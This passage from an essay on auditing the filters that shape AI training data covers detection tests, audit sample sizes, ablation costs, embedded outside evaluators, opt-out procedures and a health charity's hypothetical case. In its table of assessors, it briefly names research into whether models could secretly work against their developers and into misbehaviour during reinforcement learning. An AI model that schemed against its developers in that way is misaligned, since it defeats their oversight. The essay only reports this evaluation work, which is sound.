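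A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the line from another copy. The tool also misses paraphrases. All three tools search only the text they are given, which is usually what survived filtering. They can show that a page is missing but not which filter removed it, unless the developer also publishes the corpus from before that filter.

Checks that need the corpus don't work for a closed model, so outsiders can only look for traces of a page in the model's output. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, it almost certainly trained on a copy, but a failure to reproduce it proves very little. Statistical tests compare the probabilities a model gives to suspected training text and to similar text it hasn't seen. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that in most settings such tests barely did better than random guessing, even on open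 models. Proving that a developer left a page out is even harder.

### Auditing a filter

To audit a filter, a researcher needs a copy of it and some text with known authors or subjects. In their website study, Lucy and colleagues labelled 1,000 sentences from "about" pages by hand to train a model to recognise statements such as "I am a designer". The model found at least one role on 78% of individuals' pages. They assigned a country to 63% of the sites by looking for place names, while country endings such as .uk would have covered only about 10%. They left out race and gender, which people state less often on these pages.

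Mistakes in such labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a filter removes 30% of group A's pages and 20% of group B's. If a tenth of the pages labelled A really belong to B, and a tenth of those labelled B really belong to A, an auditor will measure removal rates of 29% and 21%.

The number of pages an audit needs depends on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

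n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

pages from each group. Distinguishing 13% from 10% takes about 1,800 pages per group, and distinguishing 10.5% from 10% takes about 58,000. A small volunteer group could manage the larger number if the filter is a word list or a simple classifier.

Getting the filter is often harder. Lucy and colleagues tested only filters documented well enough for others to rebuild. They released their rebuilt versions along with the websites, so another researcher can run a new filter on the same pages and compare the results.

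To find out what a filter does to a model, the auditor also needs an ablation that compares models trained with and without the removed pages. The computing cost is roughly

cost = 6 × parameters × tokens × price per chip-hour / operations per chip-hour

The table applies this to experiments described earlier. It assumes that an NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour and rents for $2.50 an hour.

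| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German quality filters (Aynetdinov and colleagues) | 350 million | 100 billion | 150 | $360 |
| Sites that refuse AI crawlers (Fan and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 630 | $1,600 |
| Deduplication (Penedo and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | 2,500 | $6,200 |
| Text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 16,000 | $40,000 |

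The comparison needs at least two models, and training three of each kind helps to separate a real effect from chance differences between runs. Six models of the size Fan and colleagues used would cost a little over $9,000, though staff time, data processing and failed runs could easily multiply that. Models this small can show whether a filter damages knowledge of a subject, but they provide little evidence about how a large assistant would behave.

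### What embedded evaluators may examine

Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed developer's filters unless the company gives them access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit outside evaluators, mainly to study whether their models are dangerous.

Anthropic has an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the September pledge behind it. In that pledge, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Read broadly, that phrase includes pretraining data.

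Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what may be too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

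Redactions to outside assessments can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. A company could probably give the same reason for redacting its quality classifier or mixture weights.

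On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let assessors see resources including "training and evaluation data" if they need them for their work.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will study | Access most relevant to training data |
|---|---|---|
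| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether training encouraged it | "Relevant training data" and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Records of the model's attempts during that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
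| Goodfire | The model's internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Analysis of the model's internals |

Training data is therefore in scope as a possible cause of dangerous behaviour. But none of these stated aims concerns whose writing a filter removes, what the company counts as good text or how it weights languages. An assessor might come across such a decision but have no mandate to question it.

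The assessors also have limited freedom to publish. Apollo can't report something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would seriously hinder an audit of data choices, because the reason for a threshold may exist only in someone's memory. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

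Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes something closer to an appeals process. Transluce's staff have six weeks for the assessment, starting in early December. They can request more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. But only the evaluators can use this process, not the people whose text OpenAI filters.

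Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because the company can revoke any authority METR has and some METR staff have close social ties to AI companies. An evaluator without authority can still reveal facts, and a company may change course to avoid embarrassment, but the evaluator can't order it to restore anyone's pages to the training data.

### Who can get a decision changed?

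BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM in 2021–22, let people influence the corpus before training. It began with eight widely spoken languages. Any group of at least three fluent speakers could add another if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. Volunteers worked with groups such as Masakhane, which promotes language technology for Africa, to list 252 sources. About 62% of the final corpus came from sources participants selected, and the rest from a filtered web crawl. Fluent speakers set the crawl's filter thresholds for their own languages after looking at examples of what each setting would remove.

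BigScience's finished corpus covered 46 human languages. Gujarati made up about 0.04% of it, around three times its share of Common Crawl, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is a share of bytes and the other a share of pages. German, Japanese and Russian were not included, although each has over 100 million speakers. The mix of languages probably depended a good deal on who volunteered. The project lasted only about a year, so groups that formed later had no similar opportunity to take part.

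The Stack, a dataset of openly licensed code that the BigCode project first released in 2022, lets programmers opt out after their code has been collected. A programmer can enter a GitHub username on a page called "Am I in The Stack?", see which of their projects the dataset contains, and ask the maintainers to remove them without having to prove harm. The maintainers leave the code out of later versions, and anyone who downloads the dataset must agree to keep their copy up to date, but removal doesn't change models that have already been trained on the code.

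Some of these removals also reach Marin. Held explains that Marin downloads datasets from their makers instead of republishing them, so anything the makers remove will also be missing from Marin's next download. Marin uses the third version of The Stack, which its makers regularly update to honour opt-outs. Once text has been removed, though, nobody can reproduce the original corpus exactly.

Marin also plans and discusses experiments in public GitHub issues, where anyone with an account can object to a filter or a mixture weight. Critics can support their objections with Marin's own code and results. But the team has no duty to reply, and the process favours people who can read the code.

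Site owners can object to Common Crawl by email. Common Crawl lists legal requests in its registry to alert people who use the archive. The News Media Alliance doubts that these requests lead to removals, and so does DCN, another trade body. Search Engine Journal reports on a letter from DCN, whose lawyers are examining whether Common Crawl misled publishers about removals. DCN also argues that Common Crawl should ask permission before it collects anything, because "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

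The Stack and Common Crawl have procedures for removing text. BigScience was unusual in having a procedure for adding text, which people need when a filter has excluded something they think should be included.

### A health charity objects

Suppose a charity has 400 web pages of sexual health advice and suspects that a word blocklist removed many of them from Google's C4 corpus. Stranisci and colleagues name sex educators among the groups whose harmless pages such lists suppress.

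The charity first needs a record of what happened. Common Crawl's public index shows that the crawler fetched all 400 pages in the April 2019 crawl, on which C4 is based. C4 is free to download, and so is a version that the Allen Institute for AI made without the word list. The charity finds 380 of its pages in the version without the list and 95 in C4, so the list must have removed 285 pages and some other rule removed 20.

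Next, the charity has to show that the removals were mistakes. Three health workers read 100 of the 285 pages and judge 97 harmless. The charity then tests other rules. Exempting organisations on a health register would restore the charity's pages but not a nurse's blog. Sending every page the list catches to a second classifier might help both, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' biosecurity filter, but the charity would need to measure how much pornography the new rule let through.

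The charity's own pages are far too few for an ablation to show a measurable effect. At 1,000 tokens each, they come to 285,000 tokens, or 0.0003% of a training run of 100 billion. If the charity joined other health publishers and their removed pages came to 500 million tokens, or 0.5% of the run, the ablation would have a reasonable chance of showing a difference on questions about contraception or infections.

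Finding the right organisation to ask may be harder than gathering the evidence. Common Crawl collected the pages and Shutterstock compiled the list, but changing the list now wouldn't alter a corpus Google has already built. Google could issue a new version of C4, and each developer who uses C4 could switch to the version that wasn't filtered with the list. The charity may have to persuade several organisations, each of which can reasonably say that another made the decision.

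A full remedy would include giving a written reason, restoring the pages in the next version, and changing the rule so that similar pages pass. It wouldn't change existing models, though a developer could add the pages during the next model's mid-training.

Even then, an assistant might not pass on the advice. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, models that screen an assistant's inputs or outputs. Two showed moderate agreement with Shutterstock's list on which sentences to flag (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). The charity might therefore have to make its case again to whoever runs the guardrail.

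With a closed model, the charity couldn't get past the first step. Its server logs might show visits from OpenAI's crawler, but the charity couldn't tell whether a word list, a quality classifier or something else had removed its pages. For the objection to have a chance, OpenAI would have to offer a lookup that showed site owners which part of the pipeline had removed a page, and name someone who could reverse the decision.

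### Objections to opening up the choices

A lookup could tell the charity that a keyword rule had removed a page without revealing the other rules, which would address developers' most obvious objection, that their filters are trade secrets. Competitors might try to reconstruct a filter by submitting thousands of pages, so the developer could limit requests and require people to prove that they control a site. For wider questions, an auditor could run a test collection through the filters inside the company and publish only the removal rates for each group. The redactions in METR's report show that this would work better if the company and the auditor agreed in advance which figures the auditor could publish.

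Copyright is a harder problem. A lookup tool that reported which pages survived filtering would give publishers evidence for lawsuits, which Orr blames for some of the secrecy. A tool that reported only removals would reveal less, but publishers could infer which pages were kept, and the company must have copied even the removed pages in order to filter them. Developers can largely avoid the problem by using openly licensed text, as the Common Pile does. Other developers will resist disclosure because they could be sued, but that isn't a good reason for society to let them avoid it.

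Publishing a filter could also help spammers and propagandists rewrite their pages to pass it, as spammers have long done with search engines. But a developer could publish the filter after finishing the crawl, when it is too late for anyone to change the pages in it. People could still prepare for the next crawl if the developer kept the same filter, but this risk is a better argument for delaying publication than for permanent secrecy. Secrecy also makes a filter's flaws harder to find. Researchers discovered that DCLM's classifier gave top scores to some meaningless strings, and they could do so only because its developers had published enough for them to rebuild it.

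Cost is a weak objection for large developers. Marin's largest model uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The six-model ablation above would take about 0.2% as many operations. Reviewing billions of pages one at a time to handle complaints would be expensive, but staff could group complaints by rule and investigate the rules that drew the most complaints. Even $9,000 may be too much for a charity, so developers or public funders have a reason to pay for audits.

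The hardest objection is that people disagree about what a fair corpus would contain. It could reflect the number of people who speak each language, the amount they publish, or what users ask about, and each standard would give Gujarati a different share. But many complaints don't depend on settling this. If a filter meant to remove pornography also removes advice on contraception, it has failed at its purpose, and the people who wrote it would probably agree.

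Other complaints are about the standard itself, such as whether a school curriculum should define good writing. More measurement won't settle these, so it matters who decides. BigScience gave the choice to fluent speakers, who knew more about their languages than an outside engineer would, but other speakers hadn't authorized them to decide. A developer could improve on that by consulting more widely, publishing its reasons and reopening the question with each new model. Some people would still think the corpus unfair, but they would know who was responsible and when they could object.
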